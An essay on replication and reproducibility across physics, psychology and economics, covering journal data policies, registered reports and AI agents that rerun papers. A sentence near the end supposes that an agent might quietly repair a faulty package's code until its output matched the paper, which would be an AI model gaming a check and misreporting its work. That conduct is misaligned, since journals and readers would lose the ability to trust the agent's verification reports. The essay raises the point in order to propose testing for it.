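Franklin, whose study of null results covers the Weber case, thinks the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result. Weber's critics fed pulses of energy into their bars to imitate a wave, and their detectors picked the pulses up. Weber admitted that his set-up was twenty times less efficient at detecting them. The difference came from the analysis, since most groups tracked both the size and the phase (timing) of the vibration, while Weber preferred a method that tracked only its size.

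Weber replied that real waves lasted longer than the injected pulses and that his method suited long signals better. The critics then ran his method on their own data and still found nothing. Ronald Drever, who led one of the rival groups, searched specifically for long pulses and found none either.

Weber also suggested that a bar might store energy and release it when a wave passed, so a weak wave could produce a strong signal. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, describes how Drever's group tested this idea. For two months they injected pulses too small to register, and the bar never amplified one enough to detect. They also injected five equal pulses in a row. If the bar had been releasing stored energy, the early pulses should have looked larger than the later ones, but all five looked the same.

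Weber's own results had other problems. A programming error created false coincidences, and he once reported coincidences between two sets of data recorded four hours apart. His signals seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle as the earth turned towards the galactic centre, but the earth does not block gravitational waves, so the cycle should have lasted 12 hours. The 24-hour cycle later disappeared.

Collins answered that calibration assumes the injected pulse acts on the bar as a gravitational wave would. A push at one end of a bar differs from a force along its whole length, and Weber could have defended his results for longer by rejecting the comparison. Collins is right that calibration could not have forced Weber to concede. But it shifted the argument to how real waves might differ from injected pulses, and physicists could test most of Weber's suggestions. Drever said in 1974 that every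 experiment had some loophole, but the loopholes were different, so together the experiments closed most of them. He still would not call the conclusion definite.

Collins denies having argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He and Franklin wrote about the case together in 2016 and said they now disagreed mainly about historical method and the intentions of the people involved.

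Calibration worked better in a dispute over a supposed heavy neutrino. In 1985 the physicist John Simpson reported a kink in the energies of electrons from decaying tritium, as if about 3% of the decays produced a neutrino with a mass of 17 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Five other groups found no kink that year. Simpson objected that they had fitted their curves over too wide a range of energies and so hidden the kink. He was partly right. Giovanni Bonvicini later concluded that the smooth corrections some groups applied to their data could hide a kink or create one, so several of the failures to find one were inconclusive.

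A group at Argonne National Laboratory then added a little radioactive carbon to their sulphur source to distort the spectrum by a known amount. Carbon accounted for 1.34% of the decays, and their analysis gave 1.4%, with an uncertainty of 0.1%. By then the claimed share of heavy neutrinos had shrunk to just under 1%. With the pure source they measured a share of −0.04%, with uncertainties of about 0.1%, which is consistent with no heavy neutrinos. Nobody could argue that the experiment would have missed the effect, because it had just detected a distortion of about that size that was, if anything, harder to see. An experiment in Tokyo set an even lower limit, and physicists gave up on the particle.

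### The case against failed replications

Psychologists can rarely check an experiment's sensitivity by injecting a known signal. Mitchell (2014), in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications*, argues that failed replications in social psychology have no meaningful scientific value because an experiment can go wrong in so many practical ways that the most likely explanation for a failure is always that the replicator made a mistake.

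In a reply titled *Jason Mitchell's essay*, Said (2014) argues that the original experimenter may have made mistakes too, and that readers should shift their beliefs by degrees. Errors can create effects as well as hide them, as OPERA's loose cable did. The arithmetic also counts against Mitchell. If half of all replications were botched, instead of the one in five assumed in the previous section, a failure would still lower a claim's probability from 50% to 36%. Even if four in five were botched, a single failure would lower it to 45%, which makes it weak evidence but not worthless.

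Stroebe and Strack (2013) make a better argument in *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication*. They say that copying a procedure does not guarantee a test of the same hypothesis, because the same words or pictures can mean different things to different people. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of an American study from 2009 that showed people material about President Obama. A replicator today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered in the original study. If he stood for a sitting president, using him again would copy the procedure but change the test. Stroebe and Strack want replicators to show that they have recreated the psychological state the theory is about.

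But this standard is easy to abuse. An author can count a successful new version of the experiment as support for the theory and say that a failed one did not recreate the right state. A theory tested only this way could keep gaining support indefinitely, because no failure would count against it.

Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argue that replicators can reach a negative result through small choices in design and analysis, just as researchers who want a positive result can, which is a familiar criticism of original studies. In their example, Bryan and colleagues had reported in 2011 that asking Americans about "being a voter", rather than about "voting", made them more likely to vote. Alan Gerber and colleagues tried the wording on thousands of people before primary elections in 2014 and found no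 effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien argued that choices in the design and analysis of that test had hidden a real effect. Registering the plan in advance would not help, since a replicator can register a bad choice.

They are right that registration cannot make a test fair. Their claim about voters is more doubtful, because Gerber, Huber and Fang again found no advantage for the noun in a further trial, reported in 2018, that was meant to answer objections to the first.

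### Many Labs 2 and Many Labs 5

If hidden differences between studies often explain failed replications, an effect should appear in some places and not in others. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Many Labs 2* by trying to replicate 28 published findings, using protocols that experts had reviewed in advance. They gave each protocol to about half of 125 groups of participants, which together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories.

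Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) replicated at the usual 5% threshold, and 14 did when the team required *p* to be below 0.0001. The samples were so large that low power cannot explain the failures. The typical effect size, measured as the difference between group averages in standard deviations, fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the repeats.

Most of the 28 effects varied little from place to place. Eleven varied more than chance would explain, and most of those were large effects that had replicated well. Only one effect that was close to zero overall varied significantly. Results differed very little between laboratory and online participants, or with the order of the tasks. They were also much the same in Western, educated, rich societies as in others.

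These results are also hard to reconcile with Mitchell's view. The teams that failed to find some effects found others very clearly, often with the same participants in the same session, so general incompetence cannot explain the failures. But Many Labs 2 used studies short enough to combine in one sitting, and its results may not carry over to experiments that depend on elaborate staging or a skilled experimenter.

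Many Labs 2 could not show whether experts would have designed better replications than the ones that failed. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this with ten replications from the 2015 psychology project whose plans had worried the original authors. Only one of the ten had succeeded. The team revised each protocol, put it through formal peer review, and ran the revised and criticised versions side by side in several laboratories. The median total sample per finding was about 1,280 people. This design was close to the test that members of the 2015 project had proposed in their reply to Gilbert and colleagues.

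| Version of the ten studies | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| Replications in the 2015 project | 0.11 |
| The criticised protocols, run again | 0.04 |
| The revised protocols | 0.05 |

Expert revision made almost no difference on average. Combining all the evidence, including the original studies, gave effects between 0.00 and 0.15, about 78% smaller than first reported.

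The exception is a study whose 2015 replication Gilbert and colleagues had criticized for replacing Israeli military service with an American honeymoon. That replication did not reproduce the original pattern, but a revised version with a scenario closer to students' lives did. The critics were therefore right about one of their best examples, although the effect was much smaller than in the original study.

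Other evidence on context is mixed. Van Bavel and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility*, had raters who did not know the outcomes judge how far each topic in the 2015 project depended on time, place and culture. Studies on topics rated as more dependent on context were less likely to replicate, but the correlation was only −0.23. Yoel Inbar replied the same year that the link largely disappeared when social and cognitive psychology were analysed separately. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020) pooled 68 effects from 13 multi-laboratory projects and found no significant variation between sites in 48 of them. Their tests would often have missed small variation but would usually have detected moderate or large differences.

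The choice of materials seems to matter much more than the choice of participants. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy and colleagues (2020) asked up to 15 teams to design their own experiments on the same five hypotheses. For four of the five, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. This supports Stroebe and Strack's claim that a hypothesis is different from the procedure used to test it. But it counts against original studies too, since each usually tests a broad hypothesis with one set of materials.

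### Making a failure informative

Before collecting any data, a replicator can remove many of the reasons for dismissing a failed replication. The most common precaution is to have the original authors review the plan. For a special issue of replications described in *Registered Reports*, the editors invited at least one original author of each study to do so, if any were alive, and most did. When reviewers suspected that one effect might not appear in the people the first team planned to test, the editors asked a second team to test it too. Many Labs 5 suggests that such review seldom makes a failed effect replicate. It is still useful because an author who has approved a plan has less room to object to it afterwards.

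A manipulation check tests whether the procedure did what it was supposed to do. If a study claims that sadness makes people spend more, the replicators should measure whether their sad film made participants sad. Unchanged spending counts against the claim only if the film had that effect. The check can also distort the result, because asking people how they feel may change how they behave.

A positive control is an effect that everyone accepts, tested with the same equipment and the same kind of people. The carbon in the Argonne source was one. In psychology, the control should be similar to the effect under test, because a team that can reproduce a simple memory result may still run a delicate social situation badly. High statistical power protects only against bad luck in sampling. Using several sites protects against one team's mistakes, though not against a flaw all the sites share,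 and shows whether the effect varies between sites.

### Which excuses can be tested

An excuse for a failed replication is testable if it names a difference between the studies and predicts that removing that difference will bring the effect back. Strack offered one for a finding of his own. In 1988 he and two colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which produces a sort of smile, than while holding it between their lips. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the study and found an average difference of 0.03 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.82 in the original. Strack objected that the replicators had pointed a camera at the participants, which might have made them self-conscious.

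Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018) ran the study with and without a camera and found the effect only without one. But their experiment was small, and its evidence that the camera made the difference was weak. A much larger collaboration reported in 2022 that copying a smile or deliberately making one slightly raised people's happiness, but its results for the pen method were inconclusive. The objection about the camera was fair and led to new experiments, but so far they have not confirmed the original finding.

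Other excuses protect a claim from any contrary result. Braude (2013), writing as editor of a journal devoted to fringe science, defends research on precognition and cold fusion by pointing out that no two experiments are identical. He says scientists ignore the differences when results agree and invoke them when results disagree, which is often true. But he also suggests that perhaps only the original experimenter should be expected to succeed. If so, no outsider's failure could count against the effect, and no one could distinguish the original experimenter's success from a mistake. The cold fusion proponents' appeal to an unknown combination of conditions has the same weakness until someone names the combination.

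Unspecified skill is a harder case, because some real skills are difficult to write down. The laser that Collins studied required such skill, and its builder got it working only after a series of adjustments. But researchers can test for a skill without describing it. The original team can work alongside the replicators, or run its own procedure while outsiders randomly choose which samples are real and which are controls and keep the choice hidden. If the effect then appears, the replicators have something to learn from the original team. If it does not, a lack of skill no longer explains why the replicators failed.

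An excuse for a failed repeat can also save a claim by narrowing it. A finding about how people vote may be true only in closely fought elections. If the paper presented it as a finding about voters in general, it deserves credit only for the narrower claim, and only after someone has tested that claim on new data.

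## Journal data and code requirements, and what reruns find

When a replication fails, defenders of the original result usually blame something that changed between the two studies, such as the participants, the equipment or the experimenter's skill. A reproducibility check leaves little room for such excuses, because the checker runs the original analysis on the original data. If the numbers differ, someone probably made a mistake in the analysis, the write-up or the rerun. The check also takes hours or days, while a replication can take years. But it requires the original data, and it works much better with the original code. Journals have spent about forty years working out how to get both from authors.

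### From sharing on request to a rerun before publication

Journals long left it to authors to share data with anyone who asked. For *The Poor Availability of Psychological Research Data for Reanalysis* (2006), Jelte Wicherts and three colleagues requested the data behind 141 recent articles in journals of the American Psychological Association. The articles' authors had agreed to share their data as a condition of publication, but 73% did not share it.

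The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* was one of the first journals with a data policy, and William Dewald, Jerry Thursby and Richard Anderson tested it in 1986. According to *Reproducibility in Management Science* by Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023), only eight of the first 54 studies under the policy came with materials good enough to attempt a rerun. Four of the eight could be reproduced without major problems. The three economists concluded that inadvertent errors in published work were common.

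The journal's later archive did not help much. The journal published 186 relevant articles between 1996 and 2002. A second team tried to rerun 62 that had data and code on file, and reproduced 14. The *American Economic Review*, one of the leading journals in economics, introduced its own data and code policy in 2004. Philip Glandon examined 39 of its studies from 2006 to 2008 and found that only 20 had a complete archive.

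Journals in this period collected files but did little to check that they were complete or that the code ran. A team that examined 203 economics studies published in 2016 found code for 72% of them, and the code ran without errors in 40% of attempts. The team reproduced 37% of the studies, but only 14% from the raw data.

The American Economic Association, which publishes the *Review*, changed its approach in 2019, after appointing the economist Lars Vilhuber as a paid data editor with a budget for assistants. His office reruns the analysis in every data and code package before the association's journals give a paper final acceptance. The *American Journal of Political Science* has used the Odum Institute, an outside body, to do its checks.

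A rerun before publication is more practical than one years later because the authors still have their files, remember what they did and want the journal to accept the paper. The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* reviewed data and code before publication, and Nicholas Eubank reported in 2016 that only 4 of 24 packages reproduced the results without modification. If the journal had only archived what authors sent, later readers would have had to repair the other 20 themselves.

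Journals have copied their data and code rules from one another. The *Journal of Marketing* modelled its 2022 policy heavily on that of *Management Science*, which had borrowed from the American Economic Association's. Among the 62 social science journals that the SCORE programme sampled, 17 required authors to share data in 2018 and 32 did by mid-2025. The number that checked reproducibility before publication rose from 2 to 12. Most journals with a data rule still don't check before publication that the deposited files produce the reported numbers.

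Funders have also made rules, though these usually require only sharing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, introduced a data-sharing policy in January 2023. Applicants whose work will generate scientific data must submit a plan for managing and sharing it, and following the approved plan becomes a condition of the grant. They must share the data by publication or the end of the grant, whichever comes first. The previous policy, from 2003, covered only applicants asking for $500,000 or more in a single year. But the 2023 policy allows researchers to limit sharing for legal, ethical or technical reasons, and it does not require anyone to rerun an analysis.

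### One check, step by step

The large business journal *Management Science* applies its *Code and Data Disclosure Policy* (2019, last revised in April 2026) from submission, before peer review. A researcher submitting a laboratory experiment, for example, fills in a page on the website AsCollected, recording what data she used and which author did what. The journal wants a record of who collected and cleaned the data because it makes both honest errors and misconduct easier to trace. She also explains how she will meet the rest of the policy.

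If the journal accepts the paper, she has to hand over a package before it goes into production. For an experiment, the package contains:

- the instructions that participants saw;
- the rules for who could take part;
- the programs that ran the experiment and analysed the results;
- the raw data, with enough explanation for someone else to use them.

She does not have to supply every detail. The standard is that a peer could reproduce the "essential content" of the research.

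A checker then installs the software, runs the programs on the data and compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper. In the first years of the policy, *Management Science* relied on volunteer code and data editors, who only checked that each package was complete and tried to run the code, without comparing the output with the paper. By July 2025 even this lighter check had produced a backlog of accepted papers waiting for verification. In *Reinforcing Research Transparency at Management Science*, the editor, Loch (2025), announced that cascad, a non-profit certification agency in France, would take on some of the work. He added that problems nobody can resolve might, in rare cases, affect the decision to publish.

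The policy sets no numerical tolerance for a match. When Fišar and colleagues had volunteers rerun the journal's papers, they counted a paper as fully reproduced if every result in the main text came out exactly the same, and as largely reproduced if small differences didn't change the conclusions. These grades involve some judgement. Among the 294 papers with two independent reports, the two reports matched 59% of the time on the four-grade scale and 86% of the time on whether the paper was at least largely reproduced.

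Now suppose the researcher had studied a retailer's prices under a confidentiality agreement. The policy lets her propose an alternative. She can disguise the data by adding noise, post a random subset, create a synthetic data set that behaves like the real one, or supply summary statistics. She can also ask for a delay, normally of up to one year for code and two for data. If none of these works, she can describe the data in enough detail for others to assemble a comparable data set. An editor decides whether to accept the plan, and the published paper includes a note that it has such a plan. Researchers who use commercial databases provide their code and instructions for obtaining the data.

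These exemptions weaken the check considerably. A checker who has only a random subset or disguised data should get results that differ from the published ones, and so can't test for an exact match. Many authors who cannot share data instead supply log files, which record what the code printed when they ran it. Fišar and colleagues found complete logs for 52% of the papers that reviewers could not verify, and partial logs for another 24%. A log can expose an error in copying results from the output to the paper, but the reader still has to trust the authors about the input data.

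A journal that refused all papers relying on confidential or proprietary data would lose a lot of research. In a sample of 303 articles from an applied economics journal, only 162 relied on data that were neither confidential nor proprietary. Some journals give a checker access to data that readers cannot see, so that the checker can verify the results. The American Economic Association has used data-use agreements to do this with confidential data.

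The check costs much less than a new experiment, but it is expensive for a journal that has always relied on unpaid reviewers. The median volunteer in Fišar and colleagues' study spent four hours on a paper, and the average was more than twice that because some papers took far longer. *Management Science* began charging a $79 submission fee in August 2025 to pay for its checks. It waives the fee for members of its parent society, authors from poorer countries and anyone who reports hardship. If one submission in ten were accepted and half of all authors got a waiver, the fee would raise about $400 for each published paper. Loch explained that a charge on accepted papers alone would have to be much higher, and would raise nothing from the papers already in the backlog.

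### How many published papers can be rerun

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) started with 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, sampled to represent the journals and years. The team searched online for each paper's data and emailed the authors if they found none. They obtained author-provided data for 144 papers (24%). For 38 others, they obtained the original sources, such as a public survey, and could try to rebuild the data set.

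Analysts then tested 143 of these 182 papers. They reproduced 53.6% precisely, with every statistic they checked matching the published one, and 73.5% at least approximately. An approximate match allowed effects to differ by up to 15% and *p* values by up to 0.05. A result could therefore go from *p* = 0.04 in the paper to 0.08 in the rerun, losing its statistical significance, and still count as approximately reproduced.

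Both percentages leave out the papers that nobody could test. The 105 papers that reproduced at least approximately are 17.5% of the original 600, and that is the right figure for how much of this literature an outsider can verify. The 73.5% figure is probably closer to the share of papers that report their analyses accurately, since many of the missing data sets would presumably have reproduced the published numbers. But authors who know that their files are a mess may be less willing to share them, so the untested papers could well be worse.

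The result depended heavily on the materials the analysts had available. The accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues gives the breakdown, though its totals differ slightly from the published ones.

| What the analysts had | Papers | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Source data that the analysts prepared themselves | 40 | 11% | 38% |

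The last row is better evidence of missing documentation than of wrong results. An analyst who starts from a raw survey has to guess which respondents the authors dropped and how they combined the answers, and any wrong guess changes the numbers. A failed rerun from source data is therefore weak evidence against a paper. An analyst with the authors' data and code has much less to guess, so the 12% of papers that still failed are more worrying, though the software may have changed or the analyst may have made a mistake. For seven of the 145 papers in the manuscript, the analysts judged the materials inadequate to test the claim, and the team counted these as failures.

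Recent papers did better overall, but only because their authors shared more. Among the papers that analysts reran, the year of publication made no detectable difference.

### The effect of the rule and the kind of paper it attracts

Papers from journals with a sharing requirement did much better in SCORE, as a follow-up analysis in the manuscript shows.

| Journal's requirement | Papers with data available | Precisely reproduced, of those tested |
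|---|---|---|
| None of these | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| Data | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Data and code | 66.2% | 71.9% |
| Data, code and a check before publication | 100% | 65.0% |

The data cannot separate the effect of a journal's rules from the habits of its field. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one of these requirements, against 7% of the journals in other fields. Analysts precisely reproduced about two thirds of the economics and political science papers they tested, and 38% of those from other fields. That gap is nearly the same size as the one in the table. Economists may write cleaner code because their journals require it, or the journals may have been able to require it because economists already worked that way. The last row of the table is also based on very few journals. Miske and colleagues treat the association as a hypothesis for others to test.

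Comparing one journal before and after a policy change removes some of the problem. Fišar and colleagues recruited 733 volunteers to rerun the analyses in *Management Science* articles from before and after its 2019 policy. Before the policy, the journal encouraged sharing but did not require it. Only 42 of the 334 articles from that period had a package, and the volunteers at least largely reproduced 22 of the 40 packages they assessed (55%), or 6.6% of all 334 articles. Under the new policy, they at least largely reproduced 67.5% of the 419 articles assessed.

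Most of this improvement came from having packages to check. If every earlier article had come with a package, and these had worked as often as the voluntary ones did, the success rate before the policy would have been 55% instead of 6.6%. That accounts for about 48 of the 61 percentage points. The remaining 12.5 points are the difference between required and voluntary packages, which could be due to chance because there were only 40 voluntary packages.

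The difference is clearer when papers with inaccessible data, or software that reviewers could not run, are excluded. Volunteers then reproduced 95% of the articles under the policy and 76% of the earlier ones. The earlier work, which was shared voluntarily, should have been easy to reproduce, because more than half of the researchers who shared it worked in behavioural economics, where researchers run their own experiments and own the data. None came from finance, where many data sets are commercial. Their packages failed more often because code was missing or did not work, faults that a completeness check would catch. So the rule probably improved the packages as well as increasing their number.

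But Fišar and colleagues note that their design cannot establish cause. Attitudes to sharing were changing anyway, and older code may fail because software has changed. The policy could also have changed which papers the journal received, if researchers with secret data took their work elsewhere. Not all of them did, since reviewers could not get some or all of the data for 29% of the articles under the policy. Where two reports disagreed, the team used the better one, though using the worse one would have lowered the 95% only to 91%.

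Success rates ranged from 42% to 100% across the journal's departments. Fišar and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to access to data, because every laboratory or online experiment came with its data, while many studies of companies or markets could not include theirs. When they controlled for method, behavioural economics no longer did significantly better than finance. But departments still differed about as widely, with accounting now doing better than finance and big data analytics doing worse. A journal that publishes mostly experiments could therefore have a better record than a finance journal with stricter rules.

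*Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke et al., 2018) compared articles published in the psychology journal *Cognition* before and after it made open data mandatory. The share with a statement that the data were available rose from 25% to 78%. Of the data sets described as available, the share that was complete and understandable rose from 22% to 62%. The team then tried to reproduce the results of 35 articles with usable data and succeeded for 22, though 11 of those required the original authors' help. For the other 13, it saw no clear sign that the errors undermined the conclusions. A mandate without a check gets journals many more data sets, but many of them still need their authors to explain them.

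### What a successful rerun misses

Rerunning an analysis repeats any mistakes in it. The Institute for Replication, a network led by the economist Abel Brodeur, organises events where teams rerun the analyses in recent papers and check the code for errors. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, 2024) reports on 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% were computationally reproducible, but the teams found coding errors in about a quarter, excluding minor faults such as a missing software package. A journal that only ran the code and compared the numbers would have passed many of the papers with errors. The journals in this sample generally require authors to share data and code, so 85% is not a fair estimate for research in general.

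Rerunning the code also doesn't reveal a bad design. For example, the economist whose survey showed that a training course raised wages by 8% would get the same figure on every rerun. But if the most ambitious workers chose to take the course, they might have earned more than others even without it.

A rerun also cannot reveal that a result depends on one particular way of analysing the data. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) studied how common this is in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave the data for each claim to at least five independent analysts. Each analyst read the original paper, chose the analysis that seemed best and reported a single main result. In total, 457 analysts produced 504 analyses.

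SCORE had already tried to reproduce most of these papers, and the team dropped any that failed (nine had not been tested). Any disagreements were therefore mostly in addition to the problems an ordinary rerun finds. The team measured effects in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Only 34% of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original, and 57% fell within 0.20. The new effects also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35, compared with 0.43 originally.

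Conclusions held up better than effect sizes. In 74% of the analyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original paper. Another 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. All the analysts agreed with the original paper on 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed on 80.

Only 34 claims won unanimous support, partly because unanimity is a demanding standard. If each analyst had a 74% chance of agreeing with any claim, five analysts would all agree only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The observed figure is higher, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis while others are fragile. Rerunning the original code could not have shown this. Nearly half of the experimental claims won unanimous support, compared with less than a third of the observational ones, probably because an experimenter who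 controls the conditions leaves the analyst with fewer choices.

A disagreement doesn't always mean that the original result was fragile. Some analysts may have made poor choices, although their self-rated expertise made no visible difference and other researchers reviewed a sample of the analyses. Analysts may also have liked finding something new, while reading the original paper could have drawn them towards its method. Aczel and colleagues could not say whether their analysts' choices were better or worse than the original ones. Still, knowing only that a result reproduces is not enough to conclude that another competent analyst would have found the same effect.

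Invented data are the most serious problem that a rerun misses, but sharing the data can expose them if someone looks beyond the final numbers. In 2012 a team of five psychologists and business researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top instead of at the bottom. One of their studies used mileage that thousands of customers had reported to a car insurer. The finding became well known. In 2020 the same five and other researchers reported that they could not replicate the effect, and posted the insurance data from the original study with their paper.

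In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, published an analysis by anonymous researchers. Every distance driven from zero to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and none was higher, whereas real mileage bunches around a typical value, with few people driving very little or very much. Half of the entries were also in a different font from the rest, and seemed to be copies of the others with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added. The journal retracted the paper the following month. Running the original analysis on that file would have reproduced the published result. The fraud was discovered nine years after publication because the authors had posted the data and somebody was suspicious enough to plot them.

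A data rule therefore helps catch missing files, broken code and copying errors before publication. It also lets anyone look for deeper faults in the archived data and code later, though this depends on readers taking the trouble. The new disclosure form at *Management Science* is meant to help them, because a record of who handled the data narrows the search when something looks wrong. None of these measures tests whether a finding holds on new data, and in SCORE's replication study the findings of about half of the papers did not.

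### AI agents that rerun papers

Checking is limited mainly by the supply of volunteers and by backlogs, so researchers have tested whether AI agents can do the work. An agent here is a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the output and decide what to do next. Some tests give the agent the authors' code, while others give it only the paper, which makes the task much harder.

The Institute for Replication ran one of the few randomised comparisons of AI with people, reported in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, used AI as an assistant, or let AI lead with as little guidance as possible. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced papers at similar rates, but the AI-led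 teams' success rate was 57 percentage points below that of the human-only teams.

Help from AI did not raise the rate of successful reruns, and the difference in finding errors is at least as important. Human-only teams found about 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams, and about 1.1 more than AI-led teams. One explanation is that people who hand over the routine steps read the code less closely. But the researchers used 2024 versions of ChatGPT, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about what later agents can do.

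AI agents have since become much better at rerunning existing packages. Zachary Siegel, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton published a test of this skill, CORE-Bench, in 2024, drawing on 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. At its hardest level, the agent gets the code and data but no instructions for running them. It has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. The best agent in the original paper completed 21% of these tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, running in the company's coding tool, had scored 78%. After correcting faults in the automatic grading, he raised the score to 95% and declared the benchmark solved.

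PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests the harder task of reproducing a paper without seeing its authors' code. The agent reads one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write all the code and run the experiments. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 separately graded parts. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, doctoral researchers in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours of work, while the best model tested reached 27%. Much stronger models have appeared since.

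The two tests correspond roughly to the top and bottom rows of the SCORE table. If an agent can reliably run a complete package, a journal can check every paper cheaply, which could remove much of the cost that led *Management Science* to introduce its fee. If the package is incomplete, an agent has to guess at the missing details, as a human analyst does. It could try many more guesses, but a mismatch would still not show whether the paper or the guess was wrong.

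CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results had already been reproduced, so that each task had a known answer. A high score therefore shows that an agent can confirm a sound package, but a journal also needs to know how often the agent would pass a faulty one, for instance by quietly repairing the code until the output matched the paper. To measure that, someone would have to plant errors in working packages and count how many the agent reports.

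## Registered reports: accepting the question before the answer is known

Rerunning an analysis cannot show how many other analyses the researchers tried first, or whether they would have published if the result had been different. Registered reports deal with both problems, because the journal promises, before anyone knows the results, to publish the study.

Two older practices share some features of registered reports. In preregistration, researchers post a dated plan in a public archive before they see the data, but no journal promises to publish the results. Trial registration applies the same idea to medicine. A 1997 US law led to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, and by 2005 leading medical journals required registration as a condition of publication.

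Accepting papers before their results are known began in parapsychology, a fringe field, where Martin Johnson introduced a prototype in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019). The modern version started at the neuroscience journal *Cortex* in 2013, and according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals have adopted it.

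### From stage 1 to stage 2

Suppose the economist who studied the training course now wants a better test. She plans to offer places at random to half of 2,000 applicants and to compare wages a year later. Her stage 1 submission contains the introduction, the hypothesis that the course raises wages, and the method. She explains why 2,000 people are enough, whom she will exclude, which statistical test she will run, and what she will conclude from each possible outcome. She also certifies that she has not begun collecting the main data.

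Reviewers then judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the design can answer it. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews plans independently of any journal, requires enough detail to prevent "undisclosed flexibility" in the procedures and analyses. A reviewer might ask what wage the economist will record for people who have no job. The answer could depend on whether she counts them as zero or leaves them out, and she has to choose before she knows which option favours her hypothesis. Another reviewer might ask for proof that the people who won places attended. Both criticisms can still improve the study because she has not run it yet.

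If the reviewers are satisfied, the editor grants in-principle acceptance, which means the journal will publish the paper as long as the author follows the plan and draws conclusions that the evidence supports. Journal of Consumer Research's *JCR Registered Report Guidelines* (2026) call the stage 1 paper a "contract" that covers both how the authors will run the study and how they will interpret it. The author usually deposits the plan in a registry and only then collects data. If she has to change the plan, she asks the editor first and reports the change.

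At stage 2 she adds the results and discussion. The template *Registered Reports Guidelines* asks reviewers to check that the introduction and hypotheses have not changed, that she followed the procedures, that quality checks such as attendance met the requirements, and that any extra analyses are sound. Reviewers cannot reopen the method or reject the paper because they dislike the result. A failed quality check can still lead to rejection, but this is rare. By 2022 *Cortex* was rejecting about 10% of registered reports at stage 1 and none at stage 2, compared with about 90% of ordinary submissions.

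### Errors that the format blocks, and errors that it leaves

The promise to publish removes the main reason for suppressing null results. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, but only 48% of negative ones were. If half of all trials were positive, about two thirds of the published trials would be positive, and doctors would overestimate how often the drugs work.

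Fixing the analysis in advance deals with a second error. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes when no effect exists has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding at least one significant result, and researchers usually have many more choices to make. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* (2026) reviewed studies of an electrical brain signal that follows mistakes and found 163 different combinations of the core data-cleaning steps among 202 studies. Researchers can reach a false positive without cheating if they stop adjusting the analysis when the result looks right.

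The third error is writing the hypothesis after seeing the results. If the economist noticed that only women's wages had risen, she could write an introduction predicting that, and readers would mistake the data that suggested the idea for a test of it. Stage 2 reviewers would notice, because they have the approved introduction. O'Mahony (2023) looked for signs of this practice in 12 registered reports and 12 ordinary papers for her doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. She found some in the ordinary papers and none in the registered reports, though 24 papers are too few to settle much.

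Registered reports still let many errors through. A perfectly planned study can produce a false positive by chance, reviewers can approve a poor questionnaire, and a dishonest team can invent data that fit the plan. The analysis can also be careless. When researchers reran the analyses from 35 registered reports in psychology that came with data and code, they reproduced only 57%, although that was better than the 31% in an earlier check of ordinary articles.

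A study can also follow its plan without producing useful evidence. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* describes a registered report on whether people trust preregistered findings more. The pilot gave clear results in the predicted direction, but the team called the full study's results "uninformative", and the journal published them as promised. The Journal of Consumer Research now asks authors to plan for this "non-informativeness risk". For the economist, the main remedy is a sample large enough to make a null result informative.

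### Credit for the design

Most journals choose papers partly for their results, but a registered report is accepted for its question and design, so a null result is published on the same terms as a positive one. Chris Chambers, who edits registered reports at *Cortex*, says on the Center for Open Science website that authors' incentives change from producing "the most beautiful story to the most accurate one".

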